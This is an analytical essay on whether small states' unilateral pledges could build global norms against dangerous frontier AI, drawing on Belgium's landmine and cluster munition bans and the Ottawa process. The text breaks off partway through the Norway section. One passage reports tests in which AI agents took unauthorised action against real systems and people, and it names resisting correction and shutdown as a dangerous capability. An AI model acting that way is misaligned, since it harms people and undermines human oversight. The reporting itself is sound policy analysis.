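# Can unilateral commitments by small states shape global norms on frontier AI?

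## How a small state's pledge could become a world norm

A unilateral commitment is a limit that a state puts on its own conduct without waiting for others to do the same. The best-known examples concern weapons. In 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban anti-personnel landmines by national law, according to its foreign ministry. In 2006 it also banned cluster munitions, which are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. No treaty prohibited either weapon when Belgium banned it. Each is now banned by a treaty that most states have joined.

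A small state could try the same with the most advanced artificial intelligence by forbidding its dangerous development at home and hoping that other states copy the rule. But almost no small state has a company able to build such a system, so the pledge would not stop any development that was about to happen, and the governments and companies that do build these systems could carry on. Whether the pledge would still matter depends on how one state's rule becomes a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave.

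### What a small state could promise

A small state is generally one without the military or economic weight to impose rules on others, though scholars have no agreed cut-off. The political scientist Margarita Petrova treats Belgium and Norway as small in *Small States and New Norms of Warfare* (2007), her study of the landmine and cluster munition bans. A middle power, such as Canada, ranks above a small state, but writers on AI use the term differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, applies it to any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some say over how people use AI. Its sample includes the European Union, Kenya and Nigeria.

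Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere also train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place both below the frontier because neither has used enough computing power in training. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or resisting correction and shutdown. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two frontier developers each reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

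A model acquires these abilities in training, and every product that runs on it inherits them. Most states had no chance to stop the foreign companies that built these models, and must now deal with the finished versions.

A government that wants to limit itself has at least four instruments, which differ mainly in whom they bind and how easily a successor could drop them. A criminal law binds everyone in the state's jurisdiction, including companies and researchers, and a later government needs parliament to repeal it. A moratorium suspends an activity, often by executive decision alone, so ministers can adopt or lift it quickly; Norway used one for cluster munitions. A political declaration states an intention but creates no legal duty. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed in September, is an example. A state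 can also refuse to host or supply an activity that others carry on, as New Zealand did when it closed its ports to nuclear ships. For AI, this would mean denying data centres, electricity or chip-making equipment to certain projects.

Governments outside the two leading AI countries have so far preferred non-binding instruments. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law. The prohibitions they mapped concern uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as the systems' capabilities. A law against developing dangerous capabilities would therefore be unusual on both counts, which is part of its appeal to anyone who wants to set a precedent.

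### The norm life cycle

The standard account of how norms spread is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. It defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Breaking a norm therefore brings disapproval, unlike breaking a rule about what is prudent or profitable. In their account, a successful norm goes through emergence, cascade and internalisation, and different people and motives drive each stage.

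In the emergence stage, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that a familiar practice is wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and campaigned for a treaty to protect the wounded and those who treat them. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from and a way of describing the problem that changes how people see it. They also meet resistance because people already hold older ideas of proper conduct. Dunant and his allies had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. At this stage, a state rarely adopts the norm without strong pressure from its own citizens.

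Once enough states have accepted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and the cascade begins. Other states then adopt it quickly, many without a domestic campaign. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute this to socialisation, in which governments that have adopted the norm praise those that follow and criticise those that do not, sometimes adding sanctions or rewards, while campaigners and international organisations monitor them. Governments give way because they want to belong and to look legitimate at home and abroad, and because their leaders care what others think of them.

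Internalisation is the last stage, when people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Few governments today would discuss whether slavery is useful. Lawyers, soldiers and officials learn the rule as part of their training and apply it out of habit. Not every norm gets this far, and many never reach the tipping point.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before one-third of all states have adopted it. The campaign for women's suffrage began at Seneca Falls in 1848, and by 1930 twenty states, about a third of those then existing, had given women the vote. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Sixty states backed a landmine ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. The United Nations now has 193 members, so a third is about 65 states.

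The one-third figure is a rough guide at best. Finnemore and Sikkink present it as a tentative hypothesis and concede that nobody had yet explained why norms tip or how to predict that one will. The norms on suffrage and landmines both spread, so they cannot show how often a campaign wins over a third of the world's states and then stalls.

Some states also matter more than others. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, and they write that a state which neither made nor used landmines would not have been critical to the landmine ban. France and Britain both produced mines, so their support carried more weight when they came to back the ban in mid-1997. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. But not every critical state has to join. The United States refused to sign the landmine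 treaty, and the norm still cascaded.

Women's suffrage is a limited precedent for small states' pledges on frontier AI. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote first, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. But New Zealand's law achieved part of the movement's goal on the day it took effect, because it enfranchised the women who lived there. A country with no frontier developer has nothing comparable to change at home. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, it could be a critical state only through its standing or its control of something that developers need.

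Some norms may also spread more easily than others. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that clear and specific norms do well, especially rules against bodily harm to innocent people when the chain from cause to injury is short. Landmine injuries are an example of such a short chain. They also report the view of Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons and did not think a norm's content determines whether it succeeds. He argued that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, and that the taboo owed much to an older prohibition on poison. If Price is right, campaigners against dangerous AI could partly make up for a longer chain from cause to injury by tying their cause to prohibitions that states already accept, such as the one on biological weapons.

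### Four routes to influence

A pledge can have a direct effect by removing a stockpile, factory or supplier. For most small states, this effect on frontier AI is close to nil today, though it is larger for those that host large data centres or make parts for the chip industry. If the United States or China imposed strict rules, developers might look for somewhere else to train their models, and a ban could prevent a small state from becoming that place. This benefit depends on the larger powers acting first, which is what the pledge is supposed to encourage.

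A small state's pledge can also work as an example. A law in force shows other governments that such a law is possible and gives their campaigners a text to copy. The clearest case is Belgium's ban on cluster munitions. Garcia (2012), in *Banning Evil*, draws on John Borrie's history of the campaign to describe how the ban spurred Norway, which went on to lead the international talks, though Belgium took no leading part in them. Petrova's study traces the first steps in both countries to committed individuals, partnerships between policymakers and campaign groups, and media interest. This suggests an example probably needs such people in the next country too, and the first government cannot supply them.

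A third possibility is for a state that has already bound itself to use its convening power and invite others to negotiate. How useful this is depends on what the existing forum can do, and for weapons that forum is usually the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office, states adopted the convention in 1980 and it entered into force in 1983. Its main text contains general provisions, and its five protocols contain the prohibitions and restrictions. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind after a war. Any party may propose a further protocol, and the parties review the convention every five years. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128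 parties as of March 2025, including China.

The parties decide by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) explains that consensus exists when no state formally objects. A government may let a text through while recording its dislike of parts of it, but one objection stops it. This rule keeps militarily important states, including sceptics, in the negotiations, but it slows everything they are sceptical about. It can also hide how many sceptics there are. Ebo and Prizeman observe that in the Conference on Disarmament, which also decides by consensus, states can shelter behind the one delegation willing to object.

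This rule has a weaker legal basis than its effects suggest. According to IFSH's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from a peace research institute in Hamburg, the delegates of 1980 adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The convention requires states to adopt later protocols in the same manner as the original, and the practice became a rule. UN lawyers advised in 1995 that the parties could choose another procedure, but they never have. Since 1980 the forum has banned only one more type of weapon, blinding lasers, in a 1995 protocol adopted before any army had used them.

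The latest instance came on 21 November 2026, when the parties ended a review conference in Geneva without opening treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decision. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) reports the same outcome, along with warnings from humanitarian groups that military AI is moving far faster than diplomacy.

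Willing states can negotiate outside the CCW under rules that stop any single state from blocking a treaty, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. At the 1997 conference on the landmine text, hosted by Norway, delegates could settle a question by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. Somebody has to call such a meeting, pay for it and draft the first text, and a small state can do all three without owning any of the weapons. IFSH fairly objects that opponents who keep hearing the arguments inside the CCW may slowly shift their position, and that states negotiating separately lose that influence over them.

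Stigma is the remaining route, and the only one that needs no cooperation from the states it targets. If enough governments treat a practice as shameful, those that continue may face criticism and feel obliged to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that the United States would have had no need to keep justifying its use of landmines in South Korea if there had been no norm against them. They distinguish this from a change in behaviour, since a government can apologise for a weapon for decades and keep it. Stigma also needs something that outsiders can recognise. A mine in a field is easy to photograph, but people outside an AI company may learn that a model has a dangerous capability only if somebody tests for it.

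### What to ask of each case

On landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons, a state acted before the rest. How much its move mattered depends partly on what it gave up. If a state gives up nothing, other governments have little basis for judging how seriously to take its promise, and they may suspect vanity. The suspicion has some basis, since Wohlforth, de Carvalho and colleagues, using Norway as their case, link the pursuit of status by small and middle powers to moral authority. But a government can want credit and still mean its promise, and wanting credit may even help it keep its word.

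The order in which two countries legislate does not show that the first influenced the second. The second country's own campaigners may have been at work for years, or both governments may have responded to the same war. Stronger evidence would be that officials cited the earlier law, borrowed its wording or came to a meeting that the first government had called.

Whether a norm reaches the states that hold the weapon or capability depends on what the major powers do. They may join the treaty, stay outside it but change what they buy and use, or ignore it. Any of these can happen even when a treaty has more than a hundred members.

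Finally, a pledge can harm the state that makes it. Belgium's ban on cluster munitions met resistance from arms manufacturers and, by Garcia's account, caused resentment among its NATO allies. A small state that renounced frontier AI might be harmed in a different way. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues set out to test, argues that middle-power regulation was only ever a marginal constraint on frontier development and is now counterproductive. On that view, the state would give up influence it could have used over how companies deploy AI, in return for a rule that binds none of the people building it.

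## Landmines: Belgium's 1995 law and the Ottawa process

Belgium's ban on anti-personnel mines grew out of a campaign already under way in several countries. An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close, and it can do so decades after the army that laid it has left. In 1992 six organisations from Europe and the United States founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). According to *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, an essay on the Nobel Prize website, groups working on refugees, medicine, development and human rights had all had to rearrange their work around mines, and they concluded that only eliminating the weapon would end the harm.

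Governments had begun to act too. In October 1992 the United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines for a year, and Congress later extended the moratorium. That December the European Parliament asked member states to halt exports for five years, and in February 1993 President Mitterrand of France called for a conference to review the CCW. Human Rights Watch's *Europe/Central Asia*, part of the first Landmine Monitor report in 1999, describes the Belgian decision in this context. Belgium suspended its own exports in June 1993. Campaigners founded a Belgian network of the ICBL the same year, and the report credits it with doing most to turn Belgian policy towards a national ban. The ICBL set up the Landmine Monitor, so this credit comes from the campaign itself, but at least one deputy in the Belgian parliament also credited the network.

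### The Belgian bill and its critics

On 10 March 1994 nine senators introduced a bill to ban anti-personnel mines. In *Proposition de loi relative aux mines anti-personnel*, its main sponsors, Lallemand and Dardenne (1994), argued that mines strike soldiers and civilians alike and continue to do so after a war. They doubted that the CCW could protect civilians, because nobody could effectively monitor the states that used mines or force them to comply. From the start, they also hoped that a Belgian ban would inspire the convention's signatories, who were due to review it in 1995.

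The senators wrote their ban into Belgium's 1933 weapons act, which already prohibited daggers and swordsticks but did not cover orders placed by the state. Companies and private citizens could no longer make, sell, import or export mines, with no time limit. The state, including the army, could not use, acquire or supply mines for five years, and the government could renew that ban. The army could still use mines to train clearance specialists. The law defined a mine as any device designed or adapted to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person, which included an anti-tank mine reset to go off under a person's weight and bomblets deliberately set to lie on the ground until somebody disturbed them.

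The Senate approved the bill in January 1995, and the justice committee of the House took it up on 15 February. The committee's report, *Wetsontwerp betreffende anti-personenmijnen, valstrikmijnen en soortgelijke mechanismen* (Coveliers, 1995), records the defence ministry's objections. The ministry's representative argued that mines protected Belgian soldiers and that a total ban would put Belgium at odds with NATO, since President Clinton wanted one only in the long term and until then preferred mines that self-destruct after a set time. The representative also argued that a Belgian law would do nothing for Cambodia, where fighters had scattered mines at random, whereas the Belgian army marked its minefields so that it could recover the mines later. Human Rights Watch reports that Defence Minister Delcroix had accepted serious restrictions but feared that a total ban would isolate Belgium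 within the alliance.

The deputies were unmoved. One replied that recent wars had shown the mine to be an offensive weapon that mostly hurt civilians. Another pointed out that fear of mines kept refugees from going home, which raised the cost of food aid, medical care and peacekeeping. Belgian troops had last used mines in Korea in 1951. The point about Cambodia mattered little to people who valued the law mainly as an example. The deputy Beaufays wanted Belgium to use a meeting of parliamentarians in March, and then the CCW review, to urge other countries to follow it. Saussus warned that Belgium might have to attend the review as an observer, because it had signed the convention in 1981 but, as far as he knew, had still not ratified it. The government had in fact deposited the ratification on 7 February, eight days before the committee met.

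The committee worried about two weaknesses in the bill. First, the Senate had accepted that troops could use even prohibited mines in an emergency. The ministry welcomed this as a guarantee of their safety, but Coveliers objected that a weapon banned in ordinary war for the suffering it causes could not become acceptable in a war fought out of necessity. The second weakness was the ban's five-year limit. Several deputies wanted a permanent ban, while the ministry defended the limit as a chance to reassess the international situation. Beaufays preferred gradual progress to the risk of none, and others accepted the limit to avoid delaying the law. The committee approved the bill unanimously, the House adopted it on 2 March, and the act is dated 9 March 1995.

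### What Belgium gave up

Belgium had once been a significant producer. Poudreries Réunies de Belgique (PRB) and its plants made six types of anti-personnel mine, and Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* lists eight countries where people have found Belgian mines: Angola, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Iraq, Namibia, Rwanda, Somalia and Zambia. But PRB went bankrupt in 1989, and the government had already suspended exports. By the time parliament voted, Belgium had no mine industry or trade left to give up, only a stockpile and the option of using it.

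Even the stockpile was harder to give up than the sponsors expected. The defence ministry first put it at 140,000 mines, then admitted to 340,000, and planned to destroy only a little over 100,000 in a first phase. After the law passed, the army announced that it needed to keep 120,000 for training. This was legal because the act did not expressly forbid the state to store mines. The deputy Van der Maelen introduced a second bill to close this gap.

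The House defence committee debated the bill on 26 March 1996, a year after Belgium's supposed breakthrough. According to Cuyt's (1996) report for the committee, *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van de wet van 3 januari 1933*, the defence minister conceded that most countries had not followed Belgium. The deputy Mairesse thought it dangerous for Belgium to remain an "eternal pioneer" while the rest of the world stayed behind, and suggested waiting to see how others reacted. Another deputy called it naive to give up a weapon that others would probably not hesitate to use. The committee still approved the bill by nine votes with three abstentions, but rejected an amendment that would have removed the five-year limit. Parliament passed the law on 2 May 1996 and gave the state three years to destroy its stock.

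The minister also told the committee that, apart from the law, the government had already decided to destroy two-thirds of the stock because new NATO standards required fewer mines. This made Belgium's gesture less of a sacrifice. The 1996 law added the remaining third, less a reserve for training. The army disposed of the last 45 tons in November 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Last Belgian Land Mines Destroyed*. By Human Rights Watch's count, it had destroyed 433,441 mines, about 93,000 more than the ministry had told the justice committee it owned. The main contract, with a German company, cost roughly $490,000.

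Belgium gave up little by passing the law, but the law may still have constrained it. The minister said that Belgium had cited the law to keep mine-laying out of the rules of engagement for its troops on UN and NATO missions, so the law affected what Belgium did alongside its allies.

### Who else moved early

Belgium legislated first, but several other countries had already taken steps against mines or soon did. Switzerland had stopped producing anti-personnel mines in the late 1960s, and in May 1994 it barred exports to states outside the CCW's mines protocol. In September 1995 Austria publicly gave up producing, exporting and using them, and by the end of that year it had destroyed about 116,000. Its parliament passed a ban in December 1996 that took effect on 1 January 1997. South Africa announced a ban in February 1997, as did Mozambique, a country that mines had badly damaged.

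The Austrian law is the best documented of these. Public debate began when Vienna hosted the CCW review in 1995. The Austrian Red Cross then wrote the first draft of the law with help from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and collected 120,000 signatures for it. The army dropped its opposition after the drafters agreed to exclude anti-tank mines and directional mines that a soldier sets off by remote command. Austria, like Belgium, had already disposed of much of what it was banning. Human Rights Watch's explanation of how the Austrian law came about does not include Belgium's law.

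### From a failed review to a deadline

The CCW review closed in Geneva on 3 May 1996, the day after the Belgian parliament passed its second law. The parties agreed on new rules for mines but left them legal, although more than 40 states by then supported a complete ban. The new definition covered only mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, and the ICRC feared that governments would use the word "primarily" as a loophole. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, describe widespread dismay at this result. Both worked for the ICRC and attended the final negotiations. To keep up momentum, Canada announced that it would invite the states that favoured a ban to a strategy meeting later that year.

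Fifty states attended that meeting in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, and 24 more sent observers. In his closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked all governments, without advance notice, to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Only about 50 governments had publicly supported a worldwide ban, and most observers thought the new CCW rules were the strictest that states would accept for now. The president of the ICRC, the UN Secretary-General and the ICBL backed him at once.

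Axworthy asked Austria to write a first draft. Its main author, the diplomat Thomas Hajnoczi, and his colleagues kept the text short and took wording from existing treaties wherever they could, so that governments would have less to argue about. They borrowed heavily from the 1992 convention banning chemical weapons. Austrian embassies then gave the draft to their host governments and asked for comments, which allowed other states to see the text as partly theirs. About 70 states eventually sent comments.

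Support grew quickly over the following year, as the figures in Maslen and Herby's account show.

| Date | Event | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| October 1996 | Ottawa strategy conference | 50 states, plus 24 observers |
| December 1996 | UN General Assembly resolution urging a ban treaty | 157 in favour, none against, 10 abstentions |
| February 1997 | Vienna meeting on the Austrian draft | 111 governments |
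| April 1997 | Bonn meeting on verification | 121 countries |
| June 1997 | Brussels conference | 156 states, of which 97 signed the declaration |
| December 1997 | Signing of the treaty in Ottawa | 121 states |

The numbers reflect different levels of commitment to a ban. A government could attend the Vienna or Bonn meeting without favouring a ban, and a vote for the UN resolution committed it to very little. The Brussels declaration was more demanding. It required the treaty to include a complete ban on using, stockpiling, producing and transferring anti-personnel mines, the destruction of stocks, and international help with mine clearance. It also sent the Austrian draft to a conference in Oslo as the basis for negotiation. Only states that had signed the declaration could vote there.

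### Why the exceptions failed

That condition for voting mattered at least as much as the two-thirds rule. The Oslo conference opened on 1 September 1997, hosted by Norway and chaired by the South African ambassador Jakob Selebi. Unlike in the CCW, a delegation that wanted an exception could not block the text. It had to persuade states that had already signed a declaration against exceptions.

The United States asked for three exceptions, and the delegates refused them all. With Korea in mind, it wanted an exception for states supporting a UN command that had concluded an armistice. It also wanted to keep anti-personnel mines packed into mixed weapon systems, and to exempt mines that one state stored on another's territory. The delegates considered a general transition period, during which any state could have delayed applying the treaty, but the United States did not think this would be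 enough to let it join early, and they dropped the idea. Australia proposed to exempt mines whose effects could be limited to combatants, but this also failed, partly because delegates did not believe such mines existed. Another state asked to use mines in exceptional circumstances of national security, and the rest replied that this would undermine the whole treaty.

Campaigners had pressed for this outcome. Before the conference, the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* reported that many supporters of the ban would rather the United States stayed away from Oslo than came to change the draft substantially. Jody Williams, the ICBL's coordinator, had told the Brussels meeting that no government should receive a concession that weakened the treaty. The campaign chose a clear rule over a qualified one that would have included the United States, and the United States did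 not sign.

The delegates were more flexible about practical burdens. The time allowed for destroying stocks rose from one year in the first Austrian draft to four in the final text. The period for clearing minefields rose from five years to ten, and badly affected states could ask for extensions. Belgium suggested a clause that allowed governments to apply the main prohibitions provisionally before the treaty entered into force. The conference adopted the text on 18 September, ahead of schedule. Maslen and Herby credit Selebi's handling of the talks and the press attention that followed the death on 31 August of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines.

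### Why verification stayed light

Most arms control treaties of the period relied on detailed inspection, and several governments wanted the same for landmines. Germany hosted the Bonn meeting on the question and prepared a paper of options. Uruguay feared that a treaty without effective checks would amount to a statement of good intentions. But Norway, Sweden and Switzerland regarded the ban as humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, in which a clear prohibition matters more than how it is enforced. They also worried that heavy inspection duties would discourage states from joining.

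The ICRC took the same view and cited two precedents. In 1899 governments banned expanding "dum-dum" bullets over the opposition of two major powers, and in 1925 they banned the use of poison gas. Neither agreement provided for verification, and most states had respected both. The ICRC wanted as much verification as possible, including an independent body to investigate credible reports of use, but it asked governments not to let the issue delay the ban. Saint Lucia, speaking for the Organization of American States, said Central American countries were ready to share information in exchange for help clearing mines, and it preferred this to a system for catching violators.

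The treaty's compliance rules were a modest compromise. Each government must report on its stocks, its mined areas and the mines it keeps for training, first within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it and then every year. The parties meet regularly and can send a fact-finding mission if they doubt that a member is complying. Campaigners added some independent checking through the Landmine Monitor, whose researchers compare government reports with what they find in the field. Belgium helped fund this project, which examined Belgium's own record as well as those of other countries.

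In December 1997, 121 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty, and Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified it immediately. The fortieth ratification came within a year, which brought the treaty into force on 1 March 1999. Several European states have since left it.

### What started the spread

Richard Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, explains the ban by the work of campaigners outside government. He regards it as a hard case for this explanation, because scholars usually assume that states decide for themselves what their security requires. He argues that the campaigners taught states to see their interests differently. They drew attention to mines by publicising the injuries, and they built networks that reached into parliaments and ministries. They also tied the new norm to older ones, such as the rule against indiscriminate weapons and the taboo on chemical weapons. Price calls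 this grafting. Finally, they demanded that governments justify a weapon that armies had never had to defend.

The Belgian debates fit this account closely. Deputies quoted a UNICEF report on children hurt by mines. Six days after the date of the Belgian act, the British MP Harry Cohen similarly told the Commons that there were 100 million mines in 62 countries (Hansard, 1995). In July 1995 Belgium's foreign minister, Erik Derycke, suggested a convention modelled on the bans on chemical and biological weapons. When the army said it needed 120,000 mines to train its specialists, parliament asked it to explain the number and then passed a law taking most of them away.

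Price's argument is less convincing for states that had something to lose. Belgium had not laid a mine in 44 years and Austria's stocks were obsolete, so neither needed much persuading. The United States heard the same arguments and rejected a ban because of Korea. Britain and France came to support one in mid-1997, but only after elections had brought in new governments. Shame seems to have worked best where soldiers had little use for the weapon, or where new ministers had no stake in the old policy.

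There is little evidence that other governments cited Belgium's law, copied it or came to meetings because of it, as we would expect if it had started the spread of mine bans. Austria's treaty draft began with the CCW's ambiguous definition of a mine, which included the word "primarily", rather than the broader Belgian one. The second draft dropped the word after the ICRC and the ICBL had argued against it in Vienna. In France, the Socialist senator Estier and his group introduced a bill to ban mines, *Proposition de loi sur l'interdiction de la mise au point* (Estier, 1995), in July 1995, four months after the Belgian act. The timing is as consistent with the influence of the French campaign as with imitation of Belgium.

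The strongest evidence that Belgium was not the main force behind the ban comes from its own diplomats. On the day the CCW review failed, the head of the Belgian delegation said that his government was ready to spend several years on a worldwide ban, starting with a UN resolution and then, if possible, a mandate for the Conference on Disarmament. That body decides by consensus and has never produced a treaty on mines. Canada's deadline moved the issue out of that forum. In the autumn of 1996 the American delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to the United Nations record, that states had moved quickly from largely unilateral, provisional measures to the proposal for a ban. That description fits Belgium's law, but also the American export moratorium, which came first.

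The law changed Belgium's stance. The defence ministry had previously resisted a ban, and Human Rights Watch dates the government's international leadership from the law's passage in parliament. In October 1996, about two weeks after the Ottawa meeting, Belgium's UN ambassador summarised both acts in a letter and asked the Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document (Reyn, 1996). Belgium offered to host the conference at which 97 states committed themselves, and it put a campaigner on its delegation at each stage. Having already banned the weapon, the government could ask others to do so without embarrassment, and Human Rights Watch makes the same point about Austria as host of the Vienna meeting. Belgium also showed that a NATO member could renounce mines and remain in good standing, although this was never tested in a war in which Belgium needed mines.

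Jody Williams, in Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, credits small and middle powers working together with civil society. The evidence best supports that account. The ICBL and the Red Cross supplied the arguments and much of the pressure, in Belgium as elsewhere, and Canada set the deadline. If Belgium had not hosted the decisive conference, Austria or Norway probably would have. But no one was ready to replace Axworthy, and without him the campaign might have spent the next decade in the Conference on Disarmament, where Belgium had proposed to take it.

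## Cluster munitions: Belgium's ban, Norway's moratorium and the Oslo process

Belgium's ban on cluster munitions had a clearer effect abroad than its ban on mines. Its parliament outlawed the weapon in February 2006, and by November Norway had invited other governments to start work on a treaty. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009) traces the link between the two decisions. Borrie, a UN researcher, attended many of the meetings and interviewed more than 90 people. He was also a participant, having urged governments in 2006 to be ready to leave the CCW if it would not act, and Norway paid for his research.

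A cluster munition contains smaller explosives called submunitions, or bomblets. One French artillery shell held 63 of them and spread them over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres. The weapon can harm civilians during an attack, because it covers a wide area, and for years afterwards, because some bomblets fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. Governments that wanted to keep cluster munitions preferred to talk about the unexploded bomblets, since better fuses might reduce their number but would not solve the problem of the wide area.

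The CCW had avoided this question. Its 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions contained no rules specific to cluster munitions.

### The Belgian laws of 2006

Campaigners again acted first. In February 2005 Handicap International, an aid organisation that had also campaigned against landmines, called for a worldwide ban on cluster munitions. In April its Belgian section held briefings on the banks and companies involved with the weapons, and two Belgian arms firms, Forges de Zeebrugge and Mecar, immediately denied making them. A week later Philippe Mahoux, a Socialist senator who had worked with Médecins sans Frontières, introduced a bill.

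Mahoux's draft used a loose term from the French-language press, *bombes à fragmentation*. Stan Brabant of Handicap International and Kevin Bryant, a former British army engineer who had survived a landmine, helped Mahoux's office define the weapon more precisely. At a Senate hearing in June, defence officials brought a large box of submunitions to show how complicated the subject was. They wanted to exempt bomblets that destroy or disable themselves, and said the exemption would make it easier for Belgium to meet its NATO commitments. The Senate refused, and on 7 July it unanimously approved a ban on submunitions.

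The arms companies then began to lobby the House, warning of job losses in Wallonia, where most of them had their plants. The defence ministry did not intervene. In December the companies asked the deputies to exempt weapons with fewer than ten submunitions and a failure rate below 1 percent. Handicap International replied that this would not prevent civilian casualties. It took journalists to Kosovo, where NATO had dropped cluster bombs in 1999, and eventually gathered 300,000 signatures. Far-right deputies blocked a vote in January 2006 by filibustering, and in February workers from Forges de Zeebrugge demonstrated against the bill. On 16 February the House passed it without amendment, by 112 votes to 2 with 22 abstentions.

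The companies regained some of what they had lost within weeks. The leaders of the four main parties introduced a second bill to clarify the first, and parliament passed it on 3 May. It exempted submunitions that carry no explosive, such as smoke submunitions, and weapons designed only to destroy armoured vehicles, if they could not saturate an area or go off when a person came near. Petrova, in her study of the Belgian and Norwegian bans, attributes the agreement to the bill's vague wording, which let campaigners, unions, companies and the army each read it as they wished. Campaigners could then present Belgium abroad as a pioneer without dwelling on the exemptions.

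### How other governments received the law

Most CCW delegates first heard of the Belgian ban in March 2006. Norway's delegation congratulated Belgium at once. Other diplomats doubted that the law set much of a precedent, because Belgium was small, had kept a low profile on the issue and had, in their view, peculiar domestic politics. Even Belgian diplomats seemed embarrassed by it, according to Borrie. At a meeting in London the following week, other governments looked for a sign that Belgium would lead an international campaign and saw none. Belgium later supported the treaty talks and offered to host a regional meeting, but it did not join the core group of states that ran the talks. It had played a much larger role on mines in 1997.

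Still, by November 2006 Belgium's law had inspired members of parliament in Austria and France to start their own initiatives. Austria passed a ban early in 2008, but treaty talks were well advanced by then, so Belgium does not deserve all the credit for it.

The most important effect was in Norway, where the government had already promised to work for an international ban. Borrie concludes that the Belgian law helped persuade Norwegian policymakers that they had to act on this promise, but describes it as one factor in a change already well under way. Belgium's reluctance to lead may also have mattered, because it left that role open. Sweden had been active in the CCW, but a change of government there in September 2006 made it a less likely leader.

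Norway had also influenced Belgium. In June 2005, while Mahoux's bill was before the Senate, the ethics council of Norway's petroleum fund advised the government to sell its holdings in companies that made key parts for cluster weapons, and the government soon did. The sale probably cost the companies little money, but it gave critics of the weapon in Belgium and elsewhere an official decision to cite.

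### Norway's "cargo ammunition"

In 2001 Norway's parliament asked the government to support efforts towards a ban. The issue came up again in October 2002, when two jets on a NATO exercise dropped cluster bombs at the Hjerkinn test range and missed their target areas by 300 and 400 metres. The defence minister had not known that the exercise would involve cluster bombs. Norway then scrapped its old air-dropped bombs but kept artillery shells that also released bomblets. The armed forces called these shells "cargo ammunition" and treated them as a different weapon. In 2004 Norway told the CCW that it would accept no submunition with a failure rate above 1 percent.

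A coalition of the Labour, Socialist Left and Centre parties took office after the September 2005 election. In its founding agreement, it promised to "work for the introduction of an international ban on cluster bombs". The new foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had been head of the Norwegian Red Cross. As prime minister, he later helped lead the 2026 call on frontier AI. At first the coalition kept both the shells and the 1 percent rule.

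Grethe Østern, a campaigner at the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid, saw that the shells could embarrass the government into doing more. She found an ally in Tormod Strand, a reporter at the public broadcaster NRK. Strand had met a woman in Afghanistan who had been crippled as a child by a Soviet bomblet, and then discovered that Norway was still on a list of countries with stocks. Outside experts confirmed that Norway's cargo shells were cluster munitions. One of the two types carried the M-85, an Israeli-made bomblet that British forces had fired in southern Iraq in 2003.

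Norway had 53,000 of these shells. Strand believed the armed forces had deliberately misled the public, but defence officials insisted to Borrie that they had sincerely considered the shells a separate kind of weapon because the shells were fired from guns and their bomblets could self-destruct.

After NRK broadcast the story, the defence minister announced a temporary moratorium on 13 June 2006, pending new tests. Norwegian People's Aid wanted a permanent ban but had privately told the government that it could accept a moratorium for the time being. Østern explained that the moratorium helped campaigners abroad, who could now point to Norway's doubts wherever an army held the same munitions.

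### The tests and the war in Lebanon

The 1 percent rule was already in doubt. In late 2005 the British army had fired shells containing M-85 bomblets at Hjerkinn, and 2.3 percent of the bomblets failed. Norway's own tests that year also found a rate above 2 percent, though the defence minister did not know about them. Richard Moyes of Landmine Action, a British campaign group, asked Norwegian officials why they had chosen 1 percent rather than 2, and what evidence they had that tests predicted failures in war. He also argued that the danger depends on the number of bomblets fired as well as the share that fail.

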